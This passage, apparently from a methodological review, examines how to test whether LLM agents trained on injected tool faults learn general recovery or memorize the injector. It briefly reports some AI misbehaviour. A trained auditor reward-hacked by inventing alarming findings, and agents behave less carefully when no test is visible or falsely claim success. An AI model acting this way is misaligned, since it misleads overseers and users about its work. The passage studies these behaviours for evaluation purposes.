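S_k is the success rate on test cases of type k, and all three agents must be tested on the same cases. Suppose the control completes 40% of orders with a rate limit, the agent trained on all types completes 70%, and the agent that never practised on rate limits completes 58%. The ratio is (58 − 40)/(70 − 40), or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means practice on type k added nothing, 0 means practice on the other types did not help, and a negative ratio means it lowered the success rate.

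The ratio depends on the choice of control. If the control were the original model before any training, with a success rate of 20%, the ratio would rise to 38/50, or 0.76, because ordinary practice with tools raises the success of both trained agents.

The ratio becomes unstable when practice on the type itself brings little benefit. Rates of 40%, 42% and 43% would give a ratio of 1.5, which would be almost meaningless. Even the 0.6 in the first example is uncertain. If each difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the shared control gives them a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.87. A study should therefore publish the three success rates alongside the ratio. To summarize several types, it can divide the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators, which keeps a type with a tiny denominator from dominating the average.

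### Why types count for more than episodes

A thousand test episodes of a rate limit can establish how well an agent handles rate limits. They reveal very little about the next type it will meet. Suppose a team holds out K types, and fault training helps with every one of them. If the types were a random sample of those in production, the share of production types on which training fails could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

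1 − 0.05^(1/K).

This limit is 53% for four types and 31% for eight. The team would need 59 types to bring it down to 5%. The formula does not include the number of episodes, because more episodes can only make the team surer that each of its K successes is real.

Actual tests usually provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Developers tend to choose fault types that are easy to inject rather than a random sample, and related types provide overlapping evidence. Eight types that all call for waiting and retrying provide little more evidence than one would about faults that call for other responses.

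Fomin's results illustrate how a classifier's performance can be measured precisely on one collection of datasets and remain uncertain on the next dataset. With about 105,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the pooled AUC runs only from 0.911 to 0.915. Yet the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in one left-out dataset and 42.8% in another. When Fomin built the classifier on a smaller model, it caught none of the attacks in the first of these datasets.

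### How test faults leak into training

A fault type can be absent from the training list and still be familiar to the agent, most simply because its error message shares a template with a training fault. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* uses a single error sentence. If a recovery test had reused that sentence for a new tool or a new cause, the agent could have passed by recognizing it. The actual test contained no failures, so its results do not measure recovery. Searching the training and test sets for shared text catches the clearest cases. Fomin ran a check of this kind and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

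Shared habits are harder to find when one language model writes both the training and the test faults. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to simulate error messages during practice. Their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 46.75% with these specific messages and 44.00% with generic ones. The agent therefore makes some use of the messages' content, and it might also pick up the simulator's phrasing. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulator on 200 errors held out from its training and on 200 real failures from other domains, and its ratings hardly dropped. This is good evidence that the simulator writes suitable messages in unfamiliar domains, but a test would still not be independent if the same simulator wrote its messages.

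Test faults can also influence which version of the agent a team keeps, because the team may choose the training checkpoint that does best on the held-out type. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be 4.6 points too high. Fomin's comparison of four language models has a mild form of this problem, because it chooses which layer to read from each model by accuracy on the left-out datasets. For one model, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven settings tried. A team can avoid this problem by choosing checkpoints on separate cases of the training types and running the held-out type only once, at the end.

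A model may also have seen a test fault during pretraining, and the developer of the fault training may be unable to inspect the pretraining data. Shah and colleagues drew their 385 defects from closed issues and accepted fixes on GitHub, a public site for software projects, so a model pretrained on GitHub data may have seen both the fault and its repair. With an incident log, evaluators can test only on incidents from after the model's training data ends, but a new incident can still repeat an old, well-documented one.

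### Two published splits

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports a leave-one-type-out test of a reward model, which scores an agent's steps but does not act itself. The reward model uses the agent's internal activations to estimate whether a step is correct, even when an earlier step was wrong. Its first stage reads the agent's hidden state, an internal summary of the text so far. This stage tends to give higher scores to steps that agree with the earlier mistake, so a second stage corrects the estimate with information about which parts of the text the agent attends to.

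Kim and colleagues produced the earlier mistakes by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite one step in otherwise correct traces. They used four types of mistake, all agent errors rather than tool faults. They then trained the second stage without one type and tested it on that type. AUROC, also called AUC, is here the probability that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one.

| Type left out | Incorrect steps in the test | AUROC, type left out | AUROC, all types | Drop |
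|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.020 |
| Misread tool result | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.007 |
| Misuse of a tool | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 | 0.025 |
| Outdated information | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 | 0.018 |

When Kim and colleagues left out two types at once, the largest drop in AUROC was 0.032. They conclude that the second stage relies on attention patterns common to all four types. The small drops are consistent with that, but some of the test sets are too small for precise estimates, as the researchers note for the last two types. With ten incorrect steps, each accounts for a tenth of the AUROC. If just one were ranked on the wrong side of another 18% of the correct steps, that would produce the whole drop for outdated information. The six pairs are also not six independent results, because they recombine the same four types.

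Calculating a transfer ratio from these drops requires a control, meaning a second stage trained on no mistakes. Suppose the control scored 0.60 on tool misuse. The ratio would be 0.91, so nearly all the benefit would transfer. If the control scored 0.85 instead, the ratio would be 0.03, and the drop would be small only because practice on mistakes made little difference.

Leakage is also possible. GPT-4o-mini wrote the mistakes in both the training and test sets, so its style may be part of what the types have in common. The paper's main text describes first-stage training on clean traces only, but the appendix describes a mixture of clean traces and traces with mistakes. If that mixture included all four types, the supposedly unseen type had already influenced the score that the second stage corrects.

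*AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) divides test cases by their distance from the examples used to adapt an agent. The agent fills in requests for insurers to approve genome sequencing. Of 180 test records, 39 are valid. The other 141 contain a defect, such as a sample collection date before the patient's birth, and the agent should stop and name the defect. Most of these defects resemble silent faults. A coding agent studies 20 example cases and adapts the first agent by editing its prompt, replacing its language model or changing the program around it. No model's weights change, so this is adaptation in a broader sense than training.

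The defects belong to 23 classes, too many for 20 examples to cover. The cases therefore fall into three groups: 79 *seen* cases, whose class appears among the examples; 29 *near* cases, where only a related class appears; and 33 *far* cases, where neither their class nor a related one appears. Arora and Liu guarded against leakage by keeping the test records on a separate virtual machine. Only a human operator could start the final test, and the machine returned nothing but a score.

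Even so, the results did not support a clear conclusion about transfer. Unadapted agents also did much better on some groups than on others, which suggests that the groups differ in difficulty. A lower success rate on far cases therefore does not show that adaptation failed to transfer. A fairer comparison would subtract the unadapted agent's success rate from the adapted agent's within each group, and repeat the experiment with different classes among the examples so that each class is sometimes seen and sometimes far.

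The subtraction requires a matching control, but most runs lack one because the second agent could replace the language model. In one run that allowed changes only to the prompt, the share of defects the agent correctly identified rose from 5.7% to 76.6% across all three groups combined. Results also varied widely between adaptations. Three adaptations with the same examples produced overall scores of 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated tests of one adapted agent differed by less than 0.02.

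The boundary between near and far is also open to dispute, because it depends on how the researchers divided the faults into subgroups. For example, a sample dated before the patient's birth and a sample dated before an earlier test belong to different subgroups. The agent has to look in different places to find these faults, but both require it to notice that two dates are in an impossible order. If only one of them appeared among the examples, the other would count as far, even though it would be near if faults were grouped by the skill required.

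## What do tests on familiar fault types show?

Most researchers who train agents on faults set some tasks aside for testing, train the agent on the rest, and inject the same kinds of fault into both groups. This test is simpler than leaving a fault type out of training. Much of the evidence for fault training comes from *Bench2Robust*, *PALADIN* and *Learning to Act under Noise*, which rely mainly on this design.

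### New tasks with the same nine faults

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues place a program between the agent and its tools. For each call, the program picks one of ten outcomes at random.

| Outcome | What the agent receives | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A message that the request timed out after 30 seconds | 6% |
| Rate limit | Status code 429 | 5% |
| Server error | Status code 500, 502 or 503 | 5% |
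| Malformed response | Garbled or unreadable output | 4% |
| Authentication error | Status code 401 or 403 | 3% |
| Changed schema | A complaint about an unknown or missing field | 3% |
| Partial data | A normal record with important fields left empty | 5% |
| Stale data | An earlier status, such as "pending" for a delivered order | 4% |
| Factual error | Values that are wrong by 10–25% | 5% |
| No fault | The correct result | 60% |

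The first six faults are explicit and the next three are silent. An episode contains at most five of these random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool.

On top of the random faults, each training episode has one of three conditions: a retry can work, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool (for example, looking up a product by name instead of ID), or no tool can complete the task. Training starts with the first condition alone and ends with 30% of episodes in the first condition, 45% in the second and 25% in the third.

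The test includes only the first two conditions because the benchmark's grader gives no credit for tasks that cannot be completed. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues decided against rewarding the agent for stopping, since that might teach it to give up too early. After the agent encountered the unsolvable episodes, it handed over in 33.3% of training episodes, up from 23.7%, but no test measured whether it did so at the right moments.

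The 1,339 tasks, 937 for training and 402 for testing, come from a simulated online shop. Most belong to a collection of 473 tasks with general requests and 473 with ambiguous ones. Because the numbers are equal, these may be two versions of the same tasks. If so, and if the split did not keep both versions of each task together, some test tasks had another version in the training set.

The agent can get help from reinforcement learning and from a page of hints in its prompt, which needs no training. For each combination of tool and error, the hints include an estimate of how often an episode still succeeds after that error. The estimate is α/(α + β), where α and β are running counts of successful and failed episodes, initially taken from the untrained model's attempts at the training tasks. The hints also list substitutes for some tools and give rules, such as retrying at least once before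 doing anything else. The agent sees the hints throughout its training, so removing them at test time shows how much it has learned. The success rates below are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the 402 test tasks.

| Agent | Clean runs | Faults, standard tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
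| Hints only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the standard tools, training alone adds 6.3 points and hints alone add 16.8. Training adds 3.9 points when the agent already has the hints. Training alone narrows the robustness gap by about 14%, from 44.2 to 38.1 points. Success on clean runs hardly changes, so the trained agent did not simply get better at running a shop.

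These gains are relative to the untrained model, whereas a proper control would have had the same training without faults. The nearest thing to that is a run with ordinary GRPO, which stayed within a point of the untrained model under faults. But that run didn't improve success on clean tasks either (64.9%, compared with 65.3% before), so the model seems to have learned very little from it. It therefore can't show how much successful clean training would have contributed. In experiments by Chen, Cai and colleagues, clean training accounted for more than half of the total gain on noisy retail tasks.

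The program updates the hints' counts after each test episode, according to whether the benchmark's grader passed it. In a real deployment, that feedback often comes more slowly. This delay matters fairly little, because most of the benefit comes from fixed hints, which somebody could write in advance. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, success under faults was 23.2% without hints, 37.8% with fixed hints and 41.6% with updated ones.

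The large improvement from such advice suggests that the untrained agent's main problem is giving up. When faults occur, its episodes shorten from an average of 11.9 steps to 10.3, while the agent with both training and hints takes 13.4. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe two examples in which the untrained agent passes the customer to a human after a single tool error. In one, the trained agent retries after a rate limit, and in the other, it finds another tool.

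Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also break the results down by fault type. When both agents have hints, training adds 12.5 points on changed schemas, 5.6 on timeouts and only 1.0 on malformed responses. For factual errors, hints alone lower success from 33.8% to 29.2%, and training then raises it to 39.8%. All nine types were in the training mix, so the breakdown can't show whether practice on one type helped with another.

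Each trained model comes from a single training run. Five repeated evaluations of the 4B agent had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but all five tested the same weights. Judging by how widely Sakib's repeated training runs varied, a second run here could plausibly have produced half the gain or twice as much. It is somewhat reassuring that training also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success without hints at test time, from 33.3% to 37.4%.

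### Other domains and milder fault rates

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues then tested the shop agent in other domains, with no hints or further training. The tasks and tools were new, but the nine faults were the same.

| Domain | Tasks | Untrained | Trained on the shop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 584 | 30.7% | 33.4% | +2.7 points |
| Function-calling benchmark | 200 | 13.5% | 15.0% | +1.5 points |
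| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | +0.9 points |

The gains are small, and none is clearly different from zero. The function-calling gain is three extra tasks, and the telecom gain is one. If the two agents' runs are treated as independent, the standard error is about 2.7 points for the airline difference and 3.5 for the function-calling difference. The telecom test could hardly have shown a gain, because the untrained agent completes only 21.1% of those tasks even when nothing breaks. Hints written for the new domain again helped more than training did, and an untrained agent with airline hints reached 36.6%.

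Chen, Nguyen and colleagues say their standard setting isn't an estimate of real failure rates, and they repeated the shop test with fewer faults.

| Calls without a fault | Untrained, no hints | Trained, with hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6% | 43.8% | +22.2 points |
| 80% | 35.3% | 56.0% | +20.7 points |
| 90% | 49.0% | 61.4% | +12.4 points |
| 95% | 53.2% | 62.2% | +9.0 points |

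A 9-point difference remains at 95%, the mildest rate, which is encouraging because the untrained agent has much less to lose there. But the table compares an agent that has both training and hints with one that has neither. In the main test, hints alone supplied 16.8 of the combined 20.7 points, so training may account for little of the difference at 95%. Repeating the comparison without hints would have measured what training contributes at that rate, and could also have tested for memorization.

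### Stored advice and unseen tools

Vuddanti and colleagues make a larger claim for *PALADIN*, which is that recovery carries over to tools and errors the agent has never seen. About 80% of their 50,000 training traces contain a recovery, and the rest are clean. The finished agent also has a bank of about 55 example failures, each paired with a recovery action. When a call fails, the system finds the most similar example and the agent carries out its action. The agent should stop and report that it lacks permission after a 403 error, wait for the time the server specifies after a 503, and retry with growing delays after a timeout, as the retrying agent does with order 4417.

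The recovery rate is the share of failures from which the agent recovers. Ending the task with an explanation is a permitted recovery action, so the recovery rate can be well above the task success rate. AM-Thinking-V1, for example, recovers from 96.1% of failures and completes 81.2% of tasks. The table below compares the published recovery rates with those of an agent trained only on successful traces.

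| Model | Successful traces only | Recovery training with the bank | Recovery training, bank removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 79.8% | 48.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 33.5% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 51.4% | 96.1% | 81.2% |

Without the bank, Llama scores 31 points lower and does no better than the comparison agent. On this evidence, its whole advantage came from looking up the answer. The other three models stay 29 to 40 points ahead without the bank, so the training helped them, although the comparison agents may have had a different amount of training. Vuddanti and colleagues also report that agents trained on failures without written recoveries settled into a "retry-once" habit, but they give no figures.

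The agent reportedly retains 95.2% of its recovery performance on new tools, but no table in the 2025 paper supports this number. An appendix describes a test on held-out tools with the same simulator and error classification, but gives the result only as a large fraction of performance retained. Most of the remaining failures involved authentication and pagination, where each tool has its own conventions. Even if the number is right, it measures recovery only from familiar errors on unfamiliar tools.

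Vuddanti and colleagues describe a separate test set for new errors, made from unused tasks and errors missing from the bank. They give three scores for each of the four models. After rounding, eleven of the twelve scores are identical to those in the main results table. The exception is Gemma's task success, which is 87.4% in one place and 78.4% in the other. Two different test sets would almost never agree this closely, so the paper appears to contain one set of results under two descriptions. Readers therefore can't use it to calculate how much performance the agents lose on new errors.

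All of these scores depend on GPT-5, which wrote the recoveries in the training data, simulated the tools during the test and graded the outcome using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. An agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries has practised with both the style of the simulated tools and the kind of response that earns a high grade. The comparison agents had less of this practice, so part of the difference in scores may reflect familiarity with GPT-5. Measuring how much would require a test with real tools and a check of the final state.

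### Noise from the same team

The study by Chen, Cai and colleagues has the best control of the three. Its control agent trains on the same tasks with the same algorithm, GSPO (a relative of GRPO), but without disturbances. Their method, NoisyAgent, disturbs both the tools and the simulated customer. Tools return errors, truncated records, misleading information or needless detail. Customers are vague, contradict themselves or ramble. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the disturbances.

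Training starts with clean runs only. The program tracks the robustness gap separately for each kind of disturbance, and makes a disturbance harder and more common once its gap falls below 5 points. This schedule seems to matter less than including some clean runs. With disturbances of constant difficulty, the 8-billion-parameter agent lost 1.5 points on the noisy food-delivery test, compared with more than 8 when every run was disturbed.

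The next table shows how many percentage points the method gains over the GSPO control, for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

| Domain | 8B, noisy | 8B, clean | 32B, noisy | 32B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | +4.6 | +1.1 | +5.5 | +1.8 |
| Airline | +5.5 | +2.5 | +7.0 | +3.0 |
| Telecom | +4.0 | +1.8 | +4.2 | +1.5 |
| Food delivery | +5.5 | +1.0 | +5.0 | +1.8 |
| In-store services | +1.3 | +1.0 | +4.5 | +1.8 |
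| Travel | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

Under noise, the average gain is 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. Subtracting the gain on clean runs gives a difference-in-differences of 2.5 and 2.9 points. These effects are modest, but all twelve comparisons under noise show a gain, so this is the most convincing evidence of the three that practice with disturbances helps with disturbances of the same kind. The four repetitions behind each score appear to be repeated evaluations, not separate training runs, so, as usual, variation between training runs could account for some of the gain.

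The noisy scores come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adds disturbances to two existing test suites. In one example, an agent looks up a flight reservation and should find an economy ticket with one bag. The disturbed versions return a 503 error, leave out the cabin class, describe a first-class ticket with three bags, add a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra luggage, or surround the answer with system data.

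These five categories of tool noise (failed, incomplete, erroneous, misleading and redundant results) all occur in the training too, where "misleading" also covers incorrect facts. Three of the five categories of customer noise have the same names in the training. The other two, customers who drift off topic and customers who test the agent's limits, may fall under an "out-of-scope" category in the training appendix. Eight of the benchmark's twelve authors also wrote the training paper. An agent with this training that does well on the benchmark has therefore already been trained on its designers' ideas.

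The test disturbances fall into the same categories as those in training, but take new and deliberately difficult forms. Wang and colleagues searched for instructions that would make a language model write the most damaging noise possible while leaving each task solvable. They measured the damage on OpenAI's o3, then used the same instructions for every agent. The resulting test is harder than the one in *Bench2Robust*, which uses one program to produce the faults for both training and testing.

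It is less clear which disturbances the agent learned to handle, because Chen, Cai and colleagues publish only one score per domain under noise, which covers faulty tools and difficult customers together. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the categories differ greatly. GPT-4.1 completed 74.1% of clean retail tasks, 66.8% when tools returned redundant detail and 26.8% when they failed outright. A gain of 4.6 points could come almost entirely from one category, or from vague customers alone. The detailed results also need some caution, because GPT-5.2's airline scores under four kinds of customer noise are identical to its scores under four kinds of tool noise, which looks like a copying error.

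Even the test tasks may not have been new to the agents. The main text of *Learning to Act under Noise* describes training on synthetic tasks, but the appendix describes training on tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two suites from which *AgentNoiseBench* takes its tasks for these domains. If the appendix is right, the agents may have trained on some of the test tasks. The main text and appendix also give different batch sizes, so it is hard to tell which describes the published agents. The comparison with the control is fair either way, because the control trained on the same tasks.

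The trained agent's behaviour also changed in ways that had little to do with faults. On noisy retail tasks, it made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 for the control, and wrote about twice as much to the customer. Its messages were also about twice as long on clean tasks. Chen, Cai and colleagues looked at 23 noisy tasks that the trained agent completed and the untrained model did not. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered everything it needed but failed to carry out the final action. A habit of completing that last step would help with almost any disturbance, even if the agent didn't recognize what had gone wrong.

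### How far new-task results reach

A gain on new tasks shows that the agent learned more than a fixed sequence of steps for each practice task. It must have linked its response to something the tasks share, such as the error message or the fact that a call failed.

The result cannot distinguish the retrying agent from the checking agent, because the simulator's rules stay the same when the tasks change. In *Bench2Robust*, repeating a failed call is as safe in the test tasks as in the practice tasks. Real tools are less predictable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* lists calls that update only part of a record and changes that become visible only after a delay. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not simulate requests that fail after partly taking effect.

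New-task tests give the denominator of the transfer ratio if the control is sound. The numerator must come from an agent that never trained on the tested fault type, and none of the three studies provides a usable score for such an agent. *Bench2Robust* comes closest because it already scores each fault type separately. Training one more agent without the three silent faults, for example, would give the numerator for that family.

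Without a test on unfamiliar faults, the gain on familiar ones is best read as a rough ceiling, because practice on a fault usually helps with that fault at least as much as practice on others does. In *Bench2Robust*, the gain from training fell from 6.3 points to between 0.9 and 2.7 when the domain changed, even though all nine faults stayed the same. A test on new tasks with familiar faults is close to the right one for a developer whose production logs contain mostly faults that the agent has practised, with the same messages and the same safe responses. The more the logs differ from the practised faults, the less reliably the 6.3-point gain predicts performance after release.

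## How can memorization be told apart from a general recovery skill?

A fault-trained agent can improve by learning to find out what went wrong, or by learning patterns specific to the injector, the program that puts the faults in. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) uses "memorization" for a model's ability to reproduce its training examples almost exactly. Fault training needs a wider definition, because an agent can handle new orders and still depend on the injector. In this section, an agent has memorized if its recovery depends on a feature of the practice environment that production does not share. The shop's retrying agent has memorized in this sense, although it can cancel orders it had not seen in training.

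A probe is a test that changes one such feature and leaves the rest of the task alone.

| Shortcut the injector allows | Probe | If the agent memorized | If it has a general skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every timeout has the same wording | Reword the message, keep the right response | The gain from training disappears | The gain remains |
| One message always calls for one response | Keep the message, change the right response | It gives the practised response | It looks for evidence and follows it |
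| The fault always hits the same step | Move the fault to a later call | It recovers only at the practised step | It recovers about as well at either step |
| Faults are far more common than in production | Lower the rate, add harmless oddities | It raises many false alarms and wastes steps | It raises few false alarms |
| A retry always clears the fault | Make the fault permanent and the task unsolvable | It repeats the call until it runs out of steps, or claims success | It tries another route, then reports what it could not do |
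| The episode looks like a test | Remove the signs of a test | It becomes less careful | It stays as careful as before |

The control agent C has to take every probe as well, because a change can make the task harder for any agent. The useful number is the share of the training gain that survives:

gain retained = [S_probe(F) − S_probe(C)] / [S_practised(F) − S_practised(C)]

Suppose the fault-trained agent F completes 70% of orders with the practised message and 55% with a reworded one, while the control completes 40% and 38%. F's gain over the control falls from 30 points to 17, so 57% of it remains. Like the transfer ratio, this share means little when the original gain is small.

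### Swapping the message and the response

A blanket retrier, an agent that resends the request after any error, will pass a test that only rewords the error messages. A stronger test varies the message and the right response independently. The table applies this test to the cancelled order, with the blanket retrier as a third agent. The retrying agent, by contrast, gives up when it meets an unfamiliar message and tells the customer that the cancellation failed.

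| | The first request never ran | The first request ran, and the reply went astray |
|---|---|---|
| **Practised message:** "Tool execution timed out" | Retrying agent: one refund. Blanket retrier: one refund. Checking agent: one refund | Retrying agent: two refunds. Blanket retrier: two refunds. Checking agent: one refund |
| **New message:** "no response from upstream" | Retrying agent: no refund. Blanket retrier: one refund. Checking agent: one refund | Retrying agent: one refund. Blanket retrier: two refunds. Checking agent: one refund |

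All training took place in the top left cell, where the three agents tie. Further down the left column, only the retrying agent fails. Further right along the top row, both the retrying agent and the blanket retrier fail, because the message is the same but resending is now wrong. In the bottom right cell, the retrying agent leaves the right records only because it gave up, so the grader also has to read what it told the customer.

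The test is fair only if `get_order` is up to date. The evaluator should also mix the columns at random. Otherwise, an agent could pass by always resending or never resending.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and changed rules

Chu and colleagues ran a similar experiment without injected faults. A model had to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt gave them the values 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. A navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy in that test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

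These results suggest that developers should teach recovery by reinforcement learning, but in later experiments the training data seemed to matter as much as the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

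A low score on such a test is ambiguous, because the new names might confuse the model. Lin and colleagues therefore built a "fake" environment, where the prompt gives the new names but the program accepts only the old ones. A model can score well only by ignoring the prompt and answering as it did in training. The results below are for a Qwen model on Sokoban. The middle column gives the range over three sets of new names.

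| Training | Old names | New names | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, fixed names, answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, varied names, answers only | 91% | 84–92% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed names, with written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning, varied names, with written reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 55–76% | 0% |

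The first row is a very clear case of memorization. The model could still work out the solutions to the puzzles, but it kept using the old words for the moves. The model in the second row was trained with the same method on different data. Each example used four random words for the moves and defined them in the prompt, so the model had to read the prompt to answer correctly.

Varying the names did not teach the model to solve harder puzzles. On a larger grid with two boxes, the second model solved 9%, compared with 19% for the first. Combining written reasoning with varied names raised the share solved to 40%. A model can therefore stop relying on one shortcut, and pass the probe for it, without having learned a general skill.

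The comparison with reinforcement learning is less reliable. Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests. This inflates the scores, but not by enough to explain a jump from 0% to 84%. Their reinforcement learning also worked poorly on the other model, Llama, which solved only 43% of the puzzles with the old names.

The amount of training data also affects how well a skill transfers. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the models made eight attempts at each problem, while the basic fine-tuning set contained one correct solution per problem. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the models had found during reinforcement learning, nearly closed the gap between the two methods on other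 reasoning tasks. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, closed it. Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which larger sets are more likely to include.

Other replies also question whether the original comparison was fair. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues fine-tuned without long written reasoning, and that many later studies measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than gains new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that the gap exists for models that handle both images and text, but tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning data.

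Agents trained with reinforcement learning do not necessarily learn a general skill either. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five environments, such as a web shop or a simulated household, and tested them in all five. In the web shop, training a 7-billion-parameter model on easy tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Averaged over the five training runs, scores rose by about 41 points in the environment used for training and about 3 points in the others. Training in a grid world lowered the web-shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

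None of these experiments involved injected faults, so they can't show which method teaches recovery better. But they give good reason to vary what a fault means during training, whichever method a developer uses. If the same timeout sometimes calls for resending the order and sometimes for leaving it alone, the agent can't earn full reward without looking the order up. Lin and colleagues' fake environment also suggests a second score for the swap test, which is how often the agent immediately resends in the right-hand column. A high rate would show that the agent is repeating its practised response, which a low success rate can't show on its own because it could have several causes.

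The shop's test is harder than the card game in one way. Chu and colleagues stated the new rule in the prompt, so a model only had to read it. In the shop, a timeout message doesn't show which column the agent is in, so the agent has to decide to check.

### Moving the fault

Zhou and colleagues always return their errors at the first tool call, so they can separate the effect of an error's type from that of its position. If training also placed every error there, an agent could learn to expect errors at the first call. To test for this in the shop, the evaluator could move the timeout from the first cancellation to the third, after the agent has refunded two orders.

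Success can drop after such a move even if the agent did not memorize the position. In three studies with 13 open models, Woo and colleagues found that recovery behaviour after the same error feedback can depend on where the feedback appears, how much of the earlier conversation the agent can see, and how the conversation is divided into turns. Keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user turn prevented a Llama model from giving up on the task. The evaluator should therefore keep the conversation format the same when moving the fault, and check how far success drops in the control.

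### Fault rates and harmless oddities

Frequent faults teach an agent to be suspicious, which may be the right attitude in training and the wrong one in production. Suppose half of all faulty results look odd in some way, as do 5% of correct ones. If 40% of calls are faulty, as in *Bench2Robust*, the probability that an odd-looking result is faulty is

(0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 87%.

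If only 1% of calls are faulty, 9% of odd results are real faults. An agent that still distrusts odd results as it did in training will wrongly distrust ten of every eleven.

Lowering the fault rate in the test shows whether the agent adjusts to fewer faults. Even an agent with a perfect general skill will gain less in overall success, because fewer runs contain a fault. The smaller gains at low rates in *Bench2Robust* are therefore not evidence of memorization. A better measure is the recovery rate in runs with exactly one fault, alongside the success rate and number of tool calls in clean runs. An agent that had memorized the high rate would make extra lookups, retry needlessly and hand over prematurely in clean runs.

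Harmless oddities make this probe more sensitive. The shop's `get_order` might return its fields in a new order, give the price as 4,000 cents instead of €40, or add a notice that a later version of the tool is available. All these results are correct, so treating any of them as a fault is a false alarm. Agents raise false alarms even without fault training, as the 26.8% baseline in Kraishan's experiments shows.

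Suppose the control notices 40% of silent faults and raises false alarms on 10% of oddities, while the fault-trained agent notices 70% and raises false alarms on 40%. The difference between the two rates is 30 points for both agents, so the trained agent has become more suspicious without getting better at telling faults from oddities. The training would look successful if the study reported only the share of faults noticed.

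Rosu and Wang (2026) met a related problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With simple rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations to set the reward, but they still needed to include target models without hidden behaviours to keep false positives low. In their best version, these made up half of the training. Clean runs and harmless oddities could also limit false positives in fault training, and the evaluator would then need to use different oddities in the test.

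### Faults that do not clear

If every practice fault disappears on the second attempt, an agent never has to learn when to stop retrying. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes an injector whose faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent. With such an injector, an evaluator can send the same error message in two runs and let the retry succeed in only one.

The number of times an agent calls a failing tool helps distinguish memorization from a general recovery skill. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* scores this as e^−(n−1), where n is the number of invalid attempts with the failing tool. An agent that switches after one attempt scores 1, while two attempts score 0.37 and five score 0.02. This scoring suits permanent faults, but it would penalize an agent for sensibly retrying after a temporary one.

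The hardest version makes the task unsolvable, for example by shutting down every tool that can cancel an order. The agent should then honestly report that the order is still open, and perhaps hand the task over to a person. Practice in recovering from errors may not teach this. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, agents with only that practice declined just 1.7% of unsolvable tasks. An agent could pass by stopping after any error, so each unsolvable task needs a solvable version with the same first error message. To show that it can tell them apart, an agent must complete the solvable task and stop on the unsolvable one.

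### What the control groups rule out

The probes show what a trained agent's recovery depends on, but not whether fault training was necessary to produce it. Testing that requires comparing the agent with others that had a different kind of training or help.

| Control group | What it rules out if the fault-trained agent still does better |
|---|---|
| Equal training on clean tasks | The gain came from general practice with the tools and tasks |
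| Equal fine-tuning on successful runs | The gain came from imitating good traces or the style of the model that wrote them |
| Fault training with shuffled responses | The gain came from seeing error messages or learning to carry on after them |
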